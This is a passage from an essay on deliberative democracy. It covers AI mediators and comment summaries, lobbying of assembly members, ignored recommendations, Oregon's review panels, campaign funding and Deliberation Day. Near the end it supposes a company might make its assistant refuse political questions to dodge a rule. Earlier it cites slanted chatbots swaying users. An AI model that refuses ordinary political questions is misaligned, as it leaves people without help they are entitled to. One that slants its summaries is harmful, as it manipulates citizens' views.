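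Chwalisz and colleagues are more wary of tools that smooth over anger. They think assemblies should develop people's ability to reason, listen and cope with conflict, and they ask whether each use of AI strengthens or replaces those abilities. Live translation, for example, lets more people join the argument, whereas an AI that drafts a member's contribution does the member's thinking. They report that practitioners describe AI summaries handed back to the group as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. The distinction between strengthening and replacing abilities is useful, but they offer it mainly as a guide for design. The gun control experiment suggests that softening someone's words can sometimes help people listen.

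Most public bodies use AI for the less ambitious task of sorting large numbers of comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg sees great promise in this but warns that AI summaries lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might fold them into a general category or drop them. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve minority views as well as human-written ones do, and wants participants to see how the software classified their comments. No international standard yet requires either measure.

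### Can interest groups capture the process?

A small group of decision-makers is an attractive target because a lobbyist who knows the names of 99 assembly members can approach each of them in person. Members may also consult a chatbot at home between sessions, and a slanted one could influence them even if no lobbyist is involved.

Organisers can keep members' names private until the assembly ends, as some courts do with jurors, and hold confidential votes so that lobbyists can't check whether their pressure worked. Organisers can also ask members to bring any outside claims back to the group, where opponents can answer them. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 give this last safeguard some support. The others are sensible but rest on little direct evidence. No published study appears to have measured how often assembly members use chatbots between sessions, or what effect this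 has.

Whoever writes the briefing also gains influence. There is decent evidence that the checks work when the organisers are human. Participants in Dallas rated their moderators as neutral, and researchers who watched Oregon's panels found that most claims in the panels' statements were accurate, though a few statements contained a minor error. But those researchers looked at what the statements contained, and it is harder to judge what a panel never heard about. A landlords' association could influence what a panel hears by getting a seat on the advisory committee.

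An AI mediator raises the same problem with fewer checks. A mediator that favoured one side's wording could sway every group at once, much as Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots swayed individuals. Weinberg adds that public bodies often lack the staff to examine the software they buy, and that a few private companies control most of it. Organisers could run the same discussion through two different models and show members both summaries. That would expose some slants, but not any that both models share.

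Even a fair process can achieve nothing if the government ignores it. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate forward "without filter". The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. British Columbia instead let voters decide on a citizens' assembly's plan for a new voting system. In 2005, 58 per cent of them backed the plan, but it failed because the government had required 60 per cent.

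Those cases may be unusually bad. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, reported in 2020 that authorities had carried out more than half the recommendations in about three quarters of the 55 processes for which it had data. That is encouraging, but the figure may be too high, because governments that ignored an assembly have less reason to record what happened next. The best safeguard against recommendations being ignored is probably to fix in advance how they will feed into a decision, for example through a guaranteed vote in parliament or a page in the voters' pamphlet.

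Making a review permanent in law does not guarantee its funding. Oregon's legislature made the Citizens' Initiative Review permanent in 2011 but left it dependent on private money, as the Scholars Strategy Network notes. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires the review's commission to check before each general election whether it has enough money to hold a review. In 2026, no citizens' initiative qualified for the November ballot for the first time since 1966, according to News From The States (2026), so the commission had nothing to review.

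### Other ways to equalise voice

Public funding would help groups make their own case instead of relying on a panel to hear it. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the official campaign on each side could spend up to £7 million and was entitled to up to £600,000 of public money, a free mailing to voters and free broadcasts. Since finding an audience is now the main expense, the mailing and broadcasts would probably help a poor group more than the cash.

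An equal grant to both sides, without a spending limit, narrows the gap between them but does not close it. Under Tullock's simplest formula, tenants who spend £10,000 against their landlords' £100,000 have one chance in eleven of winning. If the town then gives each group another £50,000 to spend, the tenants' chance rises to two in seven. Going further would be hard in the United States, where the Supreme Court has rejected spending caps and in 2011 struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates more money when their opponents spent more.

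Funding also requires someone to decide which group speaks for each side. Seattle avoids this decision in its city elections by giving residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) estimated that the scheme increased the number of donors by about 350 per cent. A town could try the same for groups campaigning on a ballot measure, though the best-known groups would probably collect the most vouchers.

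Equal-airtime rules deal with reach directly. American broadcasters must offer rival candidates equal opportunities to appear, but this rule does not cover ballot measures. The fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, did cover them until federal regulators abolished it in 1987, arguing that it discouraged stations from discussing such issues at all.

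Such rules are a poor fit for chatbots because chatbot conversations are private. A law could instead require a general-purpose assistant to offer the other side's best arguments when someone asks about a ballot measure. This would reach people who don't read pamphlets. But a regulator would have to decide which views counted as the other side, and a company might avoid the requirement by making its assistant refuse political questions.

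All these measures leave most voters without any organised discussion. In *Deliberation Day* (2004), Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a national holiday two weeks before major American elections. People would gather in schools and community centres, discuss the main issues in small groups and question party representatives. The government would pay each person $150 to attend. The timing is good because changes in opinion fade over months. The plan also addresses the objection that only a tiny sample has deliberated.

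Deliberation Day would be expensive. If 50 million people came, the payments alone would cost $7.5 billion, and groups of 15 would need more than three million moderators. It might also widen political divisions. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs meet separately to discuss climate change and two other issues. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Deliberation Day would provide the balanced briefing and competing experts that those groups lacked, but neighbours meeting at a local school would often share the same politics.

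Online discussion could mix people from different places, and software could replace most of the moderators. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, explores this possibility using a large deliberation experiment and a follow-up at the midterm elections a year later. Nobody has tried it with a whole electorate, and people who volunteer for a study may behave better than people who turn up because it is a paid holiday. A town could test the idea much more cheaply by holding online sessions about a single vote on rent control, inviting residents of some neighbourhoods before the vote and the rest afterwards, and comparing the two groups.
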